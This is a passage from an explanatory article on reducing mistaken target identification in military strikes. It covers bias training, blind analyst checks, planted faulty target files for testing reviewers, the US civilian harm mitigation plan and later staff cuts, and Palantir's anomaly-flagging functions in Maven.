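Some evidence suggests that training can reduce bias. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a purpose-built game cut volunteers' scores on tests of bias, including confirmation bias, by about a third, and that much of the effect remained at least two months later. Those were written tests, and nobody knows how much of the effect would persist during a night shift in a strike cell. Training also could not have given the Minab reviewers the information in a database they did not see.

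Truly independent challenge looks more promising. Commands sometimes appoint a colleague to argue the other side, but experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that people respond less to someone playing a part than to someone who really disagrees. A blind check avoids this problem. An analyst who has not seen the target's label writes down what a recent image of the site appears to show. If the answer is "school, or possibly barracks", the target goes back for more work. For video, a second screener could describe the last ten minutes without having heard that the driver is a suspected bomber. Blind checks take staff, and they can't help when the imagery contains no clue.

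Armed forces could also test whether their reviewers exercise control or merely give approval. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A command could do the same in rehearsals by hiding 20 faulty target files among 1,000. Reviewers who reject 18 of the 20 are a real safeguard, but if they reject only two, the command learns before anyone is killed that their approval means very little.

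The United States built an organisation to do some of this. In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in the commands. In it, Austin also told staff to counter the biases that lead to mistaken identifications, partly by using "red teams" to challenge the prevailing view. The specialists mapped schools, homes and other civilian sites around a target, estimated who would be present and suggested less dangerous ways to strike.

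The plan addressed the right failures but was barely tested. American forces bombed relatively little in 2023 and 2024, so the low death tolls of those years are weak evidence that it worked. Hegseth's cuts then left fewer than 20 civilian harm staff across several teams, and none of them reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the staff out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, so they were easy to drop. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error, but a team whose job is to find nearby schools seems more likely than anyone else in the process to have found this one, particularly as the school had a website.

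Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. Some Central Command staff thought they had this check in February, and it could save many lives. But staff could again assume that a target without a flag is sound, which would be a milder form of the old problem. They would need to know what share of outdated records the software misses, and Palantir has not published a figure.

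A reviewer who doubts a target also needs an option besides approving it or delaying the war. A default rule could take a building off the first day's list unless someone has confirmed its use from recent imagery. Planners would object that surprise is lost after the first hours and that a headquarters left standing may be empty by the next day. Delay would matter for a few important targets, which a senior commander could exempt by name, but it would matter little for most. Holding back ten doubtful buildings out of 1,000 would have reduced the opening assault by 1 per cent.
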